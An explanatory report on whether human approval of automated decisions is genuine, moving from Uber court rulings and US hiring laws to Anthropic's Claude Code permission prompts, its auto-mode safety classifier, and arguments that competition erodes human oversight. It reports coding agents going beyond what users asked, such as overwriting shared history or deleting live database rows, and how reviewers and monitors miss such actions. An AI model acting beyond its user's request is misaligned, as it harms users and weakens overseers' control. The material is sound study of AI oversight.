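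On paper, Uber's review was a stronger approval step than most companies have, because two people had to look at each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers, holding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is from *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) by Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group that brought the case in support of the drivers.

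Several gaps in Uber's evidence persuaded the court:

- The reviewers worked remotely in Kraków, and Uber did not explain their qualifications or how much they knew.
- Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions.
- The three drivers had no chance to give their side before Uber deactivated them.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a first warning and then decided, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*.

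The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The court found that Uber, which had the records and employed the reviewers, had failed to show what the reviewers did. It did not find that they had ignored the files. A company with careful reviewers could lose in the same way if it kept no record of their work. The ruling thus gives companies a reason to log the review itself, although Article 22 does not expressly require this.

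The interview is a less reliable sign of a real review. A company could have its staff phone every driver for five minutes and read from a script. The driver would get a hearing, but the reviewer might still not be free to disagree with the software.

Uber also had to explain the automated part of its decisions, including the factors it considered and roughly how it weighted them. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person decides. Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 without that limit. Under the Dutch court's interpretation, a company that can show real human review also avoids having to explain its algorithm, which gives it another reason to claim that a person decided.

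Uber kept making that claim. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had answered the order with more information about the human review but none about the automated part. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU.

### An €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The investigation began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The French authority, CNIL, worked on the case. According to its statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the decision covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these deactivations.

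In the fraud cases, Uber's software suspended drivers before any person investigated. Uber argues that such suspensions were usually brief, but the authority treated the suspension itself as a significant decision because a suspended driver loses income immediately. Even a careful review two days later would have come too late to serve as approval. Uber has a reasonable interest in stopping fraud quickly, but waiting an hour for a person to review a driver suspected of taking detours would rarely cost it much.

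Uber is appealing the fine. It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one of the five years in question and leaves out temporary suspensions for fraud. Courts often reduce or overturn fines of this size, so Uber may end up paying far less.

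A Dutch foundation, WIE International, has brought a class action against Uber that would extend Article 22 to decisions that no person could approve one by one. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the claim, the foundation argues that Uber breaks the rule each time its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses who is offered it. These are allegations, but the Court of Appeal had already held in 2023 that Uber's pricing as a whole considerably affects drivers. If the foundation wins, Uber would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 or a different way to set pay, because a person could not approve the price of every ride before the passenger gave up waiting.

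### When the score is the decision

Uber's software and reviewers belonged to the same company, but in hiring, a vendor often produces a score and the employer makes the decision, so each can say the other is responsible. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in a case about loans, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied a number, while the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

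According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain it.

In hiring, the reasoning could apply to a vendor whose agent scores applicants from 0 to 100. Suppose a recruiter opens the files of all 1,000 applicants who score below 40 and rejects 980 of them. The vendor could not then rely on the recruiter's signature, because the employer appears to draw strongly on the score. A court could look at the pattern of results, which an ordinary log of scores and decisions would reveal, whereas the judges in the Uber case looked at how the reviewers worked.

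But a high rate of agreement does not prove carelessness, and the court set no percentage. An employer that feared the ruling could also tell recruiters to overrule the software occasionally, which would lower the agreement rate without improving the decisions. To detect this, someone would have to check whether the applicants the recruiter reinstated were better than those the recruiter left rejected.

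### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged. But in November 2025 the European Commission also proposed GDPR amendments that would have rewritten the article's ban as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. A company could have argued that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would have settled an uncertainty for companies, but an employer could then have defended fully automated rejections without even a nominal human reviewer.

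AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning the general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) made a similar criticism. Member states seem to have listened, since a draft of their first compromise text left out the proposal to weaken Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, was working on a second compromise, and the European Parliament would also have to agree to any change. Article 22 therefore still had its original wording then, and Sterling still described it as a ban in August.

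### New York City's definition of a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 40% of men and 28% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not examine how recruiters use the tool.

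The definition of a covered tool is what matters for human review. As CIO Dive reported, it starts broadly, with any computational process derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's final rule limits this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's output and considers no other factor;
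- the employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score (40%), a recruiter's reading of the CV (35%) and years of experience (25%). The law applies because the score has the greatest weight. If the employer swaps the first two weights, the law no longer applies, although most applicants would rank nearly the same. In many companies, a recruiter sees a score beside a CV and there are no written weights, so the employer decides for itself which mattered more.

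Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that companies can properly consider themselves exempt from the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. The legal advice is sound, and some employers will follow it by giving managers real control. But an employer that only claims its managers play that role also avoids paying an auditor and publishing figures that a rejected applicant might use in a discrimination lawsuit. European officials have tried to narrow the AI Act's exemption for preparatory work, which creates a similar temptation.

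### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Few employers published audit results or notices. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black had found published results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). Later, for *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would, looking for the audit reports and notices the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

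The other 373 published no audit. Some may not have used such software, some may have used it but concluded, honestly or otherwise, that their recruiters' judgement carried more weight, and some may have broken the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because an employer that considers itself exempt does not have to say so or explain why. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit cannot show that an employer has done anything wrong.

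The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools could be fair, but an employer that sees a bad audit result can also decide that its recruiters, not the tool, control hiring decisions, and leave the audit unpublished.

An active regulator could have asked employers how they used their software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks, as DLA Piper's *Critical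 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits. The auditors could not confirm these instances because they faced the same difficulty as the students, but the gap suggests that the department missed much of what an outsider could see.

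Relying on complaints was bound to work badly here, because applicants learn about the software mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that considers itself exempt sends none. Uber's drivers, by contrast, knew exactly when they had lost their accounts and had a union's support. The city has promised more active enforcement. For that to work, it would have to ask for evidence of what recruiters did with the scores, and the law does not expressly require employers to keep that evidence.

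### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulations also exempt decisions made by people, but they define what a person must do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. A business that uses such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal, must assess the risks, notify people in advance and let them opt out and obtain information, subject to some exceptions. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

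To count as human involvement, the reviewer must meet three conditions, which the law firm Kegler Brown sets out:

1. Knowledge: the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. Analysis: the reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
3. Authority: the reviewer can make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of the three conditions is not met, the decision counts as made without human involvement and the rules apply. Cigna's doctors, who reportedly signed insurance denials in batches, had knowledge and authority but would have failed the analysis condition. A junior recruiter who reads every file but is not allowed to overrule the score would fail the authority condition. National Law Review expects that fairly senior staff will therefore do the reviews, which makes the exemption expensive to use.

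The California Privacy Protection Agency defends the exemption by arguing that automated decisions carry more risk when no human is involved. That is plausible if the involvement is real, though even a well-trained manager can fall for automation bias. As in New York, the business is the first to judge whether its reviewers qualify. But an investigator in California has three specific questions to ask, and a business cannot answer any of them just by saying that its managers decide.

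### Colorado's new law

Colorado removed the exemption from the definition. Its legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it.

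The new law covers software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job. Mayer Brown explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law firm ZwillGen notes that Colorado, unlike California, does not automatically exclude decisions that a person reviews. If a person examined every output and the underlying information and reached an independent judgement, an employer might still argue that the software had no material influence, but it would have to base that argument on what happened in practice.

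After an adverse decision, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language, and the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Reviewing decisions only on request takes much less work than approving every one. If an agent rejects 900 applicants and 2% of them ask for a review, a recruiter has 18 files to read, which takes about a day at half an hour each. However, experience in health insurance suggests that few people will ask, and those who do may not be the ones the software treated worst.

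Mondaq reports that employers have to offer the review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to do so before taking action.

### What an empty review earns

Suppose a recruiter confirms an agent's 900 rejections in one hour, at four seconds each. The value of those clicks to the employer depends on the rule:

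| Rule | Do the clicks take the employer outside it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if a court or regulator asks what the recruiter did |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In practice often yes, because the employer judges how much the score counted |
| California's privacy regulations | No, because the recruiter did not analyse the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, because the agent's scores affected the outcome |

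The wording of New York's law gives employers a financial incentive to add a token human review. An employer whose recruiter looks only at the score is covered by the law. If the recruiter also glances at the CV, the employer can claim that the CV weighed more than the score and that the law therefore doesn't apply. An hour of a recruiter's time then replaces a yearly audit, and an employer whose claim is wrong faces a fine of at most $1,500 per violation.

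Under California's wording, an employer that pays a recruiter for the same hour wastes its money, because it still owes applicants every notice and right. Article 22 has the same effect and adds the risk of a very large fine. In both places, though, the employer faces consequences only if somebody investigates. Uber's drivers needed lawyers, a campaign group and two levels of court to show that its review did not count as human review, and most rejected applicants don't have that support.

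Colorado's law gives employers the least reason to hold a sham review, because adding a nominal reviewer doesn't affect whether the law applies. It also gives them little reason to have someone properly review applications before rejections go out. An employer can let the agent reject all 900 applicants and have one competent person review the cases of those who object.

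## Permission prompts in Claude Code

The hiring rules do not require anyone to measure how many wrongful rejections a recruiter catches. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has measured how well developers do a similar job when they supervise a coding agent. It sells Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In 2026 Anthropic published how often users approved the agent's requests and how often paid testers noticed a dangerous one. It also made software, instead of the user, the default reviewer.

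No law requires a developer to approve each command. Anthropic made approval the default, but developers and their employers could change that setting. Claude Code is therefore an example of what can happen to approval steps when a vendor is free to drop them and would benefit from doing so.

### From prompts to a classifier

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). A small bug fix that involved editing three files, installing a package and running the tests twice would require six approvals, so developers could not leave large tasks running unattended.

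By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic attributes to approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Developers could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to configure, or by turning off every prompt, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations.

On 24 March Anthropic introduced an optional "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides on actions in the user's place:

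1. Claude Code lets through actions that only read or search, and those that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. It lets through edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons through the case before it allows or blocks the action.
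5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot sway it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

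Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The company intended the mode for people who had turned off the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had reached 97% by August. Anthropic does not explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the most critical users may have moved to auto mode.

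Many users had already removed much of the approval step. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and Team subscriptions. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the classifier's extra computation. It argued that auto mode was safer than having the average user answer permission prompts, and that it made models built for long tasks more practical to leave running for hours. Anthropic sells access to those models, so it has a commercial interest in people leaving them running and a reason to want auto mode to be safer.

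### The default for business customers

Enterprise and cloud customers kept the old default for about six weeks longer. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Claude Enterprise and for customers who use Claude through its API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. This gave administrators time to review the new default, which Anthropic planned to extend to them within about a month.

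According to Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code, auto mode became the default for the remaining customers on 28 September. Since then, new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every subscription and provider, unless the user or an administrator has set a different default.

For its other products, Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and Team subscribers, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the same happened in their organisations. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November do not mention this change for Enterprise, so Enterprise customers probably still had to opt in to auto mode in these apps at the end of that month.

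Administrators can make manual approval the default for their whole organisation, or disable auto mode altogether. Anthropic has not announced how many have done so. That number would measure companies' demand for sign-off much better than a survey, because it would count those that deliberately chose to keep the approval step. Without it, the change of default shows only that Anthropic no longer expected most business customers to object.

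Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, are an exception and still start in manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This is consistent with the idea that legal duties protect approval steps, although the reason could also be technical.

Adding a prompt is hard once customers leave agents running unattended, as a change in November illustrates. On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before the agent sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to fewer commands and made it refuse them without asking, so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop and wait. Other releases that month both added and removed prompts.

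OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar range of settings, including modes called "Auto-review" and "Full Access". Anthropic's announcement names both modes but does not identify Codex's default for new sessions. Both companies evidently offer similar alternatives to manual approval, but that does not establish whether Anthropic was following a competitor when it changed its default.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

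Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and planted a bad request to see whether they would stop it.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

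The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and the other two figures below follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier for every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so they did little to make up for its weaknesses.

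Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, though those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, so fatigue within the session cannot explain those misses. They may have formed a habit of approving in earlier work, trusted the agent, or not understood the commands. A company that only cut the number of prompts might therefore still have reviewers who miss most dangerous commands.

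### Limits of the study

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it when announcing the product change that the study supports. Anthropic's interest could have influenced the choices behind the gap of 75 percentage points, such as which commands counted as clearly dangerous, even though the outside vendor recorded the results and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A classifier does best on commands that resemble those its designers had in mind. This one missed 17% of real cases in March, against 11% in the study, which suggests that real mistakes may be harder to recognise, although Anthropic also improved the classifier between the two tests.

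The testers worked in a practice environment, where approving the deletion of a company's customer database had no consequences for them, so they were probably less careful than developers, who could lose their jobs for it. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% is therefore an uncertain estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch at work. Even if developers caught three times that share, they would catch less than half as many as the classifier did.

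Detection rates are also not enough to judge a reviewer, because software that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study. The 0.4% figure from March suggests it blocks few, but that figure comes from Anthropic employees' work.

More seriously, the study compared the classifier only with ordinary prompts. It did not test a design in which software clears routine actions and a person decides on the few that remain, with an explanation of the risk. Such a design might work better than either, or it might do worse than the classifier alone, because the person could release commands that the software had correctly blocked. If users overruled the classifier as readily as the testers approved commands, they would release 800 of the 937 commands it stopped.

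### Real sessions and the gain in output

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

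These users had a stake in the code because it was their own, but they also chose which mode to use. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work where a mistake can destroy live data, so those sessions would look more harmful even if people and the classifier were equally good reviewers. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs across all sessions in each mode.

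The main productivity figure has a similar problem. Among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Developers who already produced a lot of code with agents had the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they may have been the first to switch. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality, and someone still has to review the extra ones.

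Even so, a company that believes its rivals gain close to 25% has a strong reason to stop approving each command, whether or not the figure reflects cause and effect.

### Plans, messages and live systems

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what result they want. It also comes before the agent has done anything, so rejecting it wastes little work. To recognise that the fortieth command is a mistake, the user would have to remember what the first 39 did.

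The 39% does not prove that people catch dangers in plans, however, because many of the rejections may mean only that the user preferred a different design. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. The figures therefore support asking people about goals and approach, and leaving software to check whether each action stays within what they approved. Anthropic could test whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan the same way it tested single commands.

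Customers' own choices suggest where else they still want approvals. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three companies for Anthropic's website. Anthropic presumably picked satisfied customers, which makes the exceptions they insist on more informative than their praise:

- At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, an engineer leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand.
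- At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.
- At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

In all three cases a mistake would affect other people or would be hard to undo. Two of the three also depend on a developer remembering to change modes when the risk is higher, which someone tired or hurried may not do. Anthropic lets organisations set rules that require a prompt for particular tools in every mode, so developers don't have to remember to switch modes to get those prompts.

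Nuro considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let engineers skip all permission checks. So before auto mode existed, an engineer there had begun to build a substitute in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent only the sensitive ones to a person.

All three companies still have people review some or all of the agent's work, and at Nuro, agents that run overnight leave finished pull requests for the morning. This fits the demand in KPMG's surveys for people who validate outputs without overseeing each action. A pull request shows what the agent changed in the code, but a company needs a log to see what else it did, such as which files it read or what it sent over the network.

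Garner's manager told Vorwerck that letting employees build their own workflows without telemetry, the automatic recording of what the software does, would be "very dangerous". Anthropic expanded what can be recorded while removing permission prompts. In September it added the outputs of web searches and connected tools to the data customers can choose to log.

Under manual approval, an audit trail could record who approved each command, even if that person had not read it. In auto mode, it would instead have to record which rule or classifier decision allowed the action.

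### Why reviewers stop noticing

Psychologists and engineers described this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

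They distinguish several causes, which operate at different speeds. Approval fatigue builds up within hours. Automation bias can affect even a fresh reviewer, and so can anchoring, the tendency to agree with a recommendation seen before forming one's own view. Skill loss takes much longer. After a year without writing or debugging code unaided, even an alert developer may no longer recognise a bad command. Anthropic's study measured only the decline within a session, so it may understate what happens to developers over years.

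In Claude Code, the developer who wants the task finished also approves each step. Accountants try to avoid that combination by having different people start and approve a payment.

Auto mode changes this problem but doesn't remove it. It brings in the user mainly after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. By then the user may not have followed the session for hours, and has to make a difficult decision knowing little about what led to it. Bainbridge's argument implies that people will perform badly in this situation.

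Mitchell and colleagues, drawing partly on work by Green from 2022, object that oversight rules list what reviewers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can at each decision. Legislators often assume that they can. The EU AI Act, for example, calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The testers in Anthropic's study knew they were being evaluated, and most still approved the dangerous command.

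Mitchell and colleagues present an argument and review other people's research, but ran no experiment of their own. Some of the evidence they cite on lasting damage to thinking skills is preliminary, and they acknowledge the objection that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users authorise an agent's actions rather than evaluating results as they do with a search engine, and that agents' abilities are growing faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's approval rates show no sign of growing scrutiny, but they cover only five months.

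### Making review work

Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for the companies that build agents and for those that use them. The measures address different causes, so a company has to know why its reviewers fail before it chooses:

- **Against anchoring:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This also leaves evidence of independent judgement, which an auditor could compare with the final decision.
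- **Against fatigue:** the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and reviewers take breaks or rotate between tasks.
- **Against loss of skill:** reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Against bad incentives:** someone who does not benefit from approval does the review, and the employer drops targets that reward sheer output.
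- **To find out whether review works:** the company tracks whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and plants known errors to see who catches them.

Planted errors are the most useful of these for a company that must prove its reviewers actually check what they approve, and they need not take much time. Suppose an employer plants five dangerous commands in each developer's queue over several months and requires the developer to stop at least three. A developer who catches 80% of such commands would pass 94% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, the rate for testers in Anthropic's study, would pass 2% of the time. This assumes that the five results are independent and that developers can't recognise the planted commands, which is harder to ensure once they know about the tests.

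Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that any measure of attention becomes less useful once people try to score well on it.

Their proposals and auto mode overlap more than the paper's title suggests. Both respond to the failure of constant prompts, and both use software for part of the checking. They differ in how much judgement they leave to software. Mitchell and colleagues would give it the checks that require no judgement and reserve people's attention for the rest, whereas Anthropic's classifier interprets what the user meant and decides whether an action is acceptable. The available evidence suggests that the classifier handles clearly dangerous commands better than ordinary prompts do, but nobody has yet tested it against reviewers with the time, incentives and training that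 Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

Such reviewers would be expensive, and the tools that help them may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Vendors have reason to listen to those users. Vorwerck says an advantage of auto mode is that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A tool designed for careful review would instead interrupt people on purpose.

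## Competition from companies that drop approvals

A company that makes its staff stop to approve AI actions competes with companies that don't. If its competitors get more work done for the same money, it may have to drop its approvals even if its managers, staff and customers would all prefer to keep them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the whole economy. The paper is mainly about the risk that people could permanently lose influence over markets, culture and governments, but its argument about companies can be judged separately.

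### How competition could remove the reviewer

Applied to approval steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become good enough to choose suppliers, set stock levels or make investments, and they do it faster and more cheaply than staff.
2. Some companies let the systems act alone, while others keep a person who approves each decision.
3. A company without approvals can double its volume by paying for more computing power. A company with approvals also has to hire and train more reviewers.
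4. Customers and investors move to the cheaper and faster companies.
5. The remaining companies drop their approvals or lose business until they close.
6. Companies that profit from autonomy use some of the money to weaken the rules that still require a person.

This sequence can happen even if nobody wants to remove people from decisions. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies will stop investing in human skills for tasks they expect to automate. Competent reviewers would then become scarce, and approvals would be worth even less.

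The conclusion depends on four premises:

- Approvals cost a company more than they save it.
- Customers care about price and speed, and won't pay extra for human review.
- Rivals can do the same work without approvals, either legally or without getting caught.
- Losses from unreviewed mistakes come too late, or fall too heavily on other people, to ruin the companies that cause them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from economic reasoning and have no data on companies that kept or dropped approvals. Among other remedies, they propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more a company gains by evading its "spirit, or letter". Box-ticking, for example, evades the spirit of a rule while obeying its letter. They add that countries that keep the rule may fall behind countries that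 don't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback loops that make the problem worse. People also respond by organising, arguing and voting, and a single disaster can reverse a trend. The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether governments could restrain companies. They answer that richer companies would gain influence over governments too. Neither paper measures how strong the opposing pressures are.

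### What an approval is worth to the company

A simple model can show when dropping approvals pays. Apart from the catch rates, its figures are illustrative.

A company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each, so review takes about 83 hours and costs $5,000 a day. One action a day would cause a $20,000 loss if nobody stopped it. Review pays for itself if

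r > C / (n × L),

where r is the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, C the daily cost of review, n the number of harmful actions a day and L the loss from each. Here the threshold is 5,000 / 20,000, or 25%.

In Anthropic's study of coding agents, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the software classifier caught 89%. The table applies these rates to the company. The other assumptions are that a software check costs one cent, the software wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, and an employee spends five minutes sorting out each wrongly blocked action.

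| Reviewer | Share caught | Loss prevented per day | Cost per day | Net result per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,000 |
| Testers, average | 13.6% | $2,720 | $5,000 | −$2,280 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $3,400 | $5,000 | −$1,600 |
| Break-even | 25% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Software classifier | 89% | $17,800 | $300 | +$17,500 |

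At the testers' rates, human approval loses money even when the testers are fresh. Adding it to the classifier would be even worse value, because the testers caught so few of the commands the classifier missed that the company would spend $5,000 a day to prevent another $110 of losses.

These rates come from developers' commands in a practice environment, and other reviewers may do much better. An accounts clerk who caught half of all forged invoices would save this company $10,000 a day, twice the cost. Few companies know their own reviewers' catch rate, so many cannot tell whether they would gain or lose by dropping approvals.

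Reviewing fewer actions also changes the result. If software selected the 500 riskiest actions and a person spent three minutes on each, review would cost $1,500 a day. If the selection included the harmful action 89% of the time, reviewers would have to stop only about one in twelve of the harmful actions they saw. At least 499 of the 500 would be harmless, so the company couldn't block them all.

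The competitive pressure on the company depends on what it sells. With average testers, a rival without approvals is $2,280 a day better off, or 23 cents per action. If customers pay $1 per action, the rival can undercut the company by about 23%. If they pay $50, the difference is less than half a percent, and few customers would switch for it.

The pressure to drop approvals is stronger when losses are rare. Losses that average $20,000 every working day could instead come as one $25 million disaster every five years. Until the disaster happened, a rival without approvals would appear to save $1.25 million a year, and a careful company might lose its customers before it could show that its caution was justified. A small rival could also go bankrupt and leave its creditors and victims to bear most of the loss.

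### What a legal duty adds to the sum

If the law required a person to approve every action, the company would still gain $570,000 over 250 working days by skipping approval. A fine would deter it only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeded that gain. With a 5% chance of getting caught each year, the fine would have to exceed $11.4 million.

The threat of losing a licence can work with fewer inspections. If the company earns $50 million in annual profit, a 2% chance of losing a year of it costs $1 million on average, or $4,000 per working day. That is enough to make the company keep an approval step, but it could make that step a formality. The table adds a version in which reviewers spend three seconds on each action and catch nothing.

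| Choice | Review | Losses | Daily total without the duty | Daily total with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| Three-second click | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 | $20,500 |
| 30-second review | $5,000 | $17,280 | $22,280 | $22,280 |

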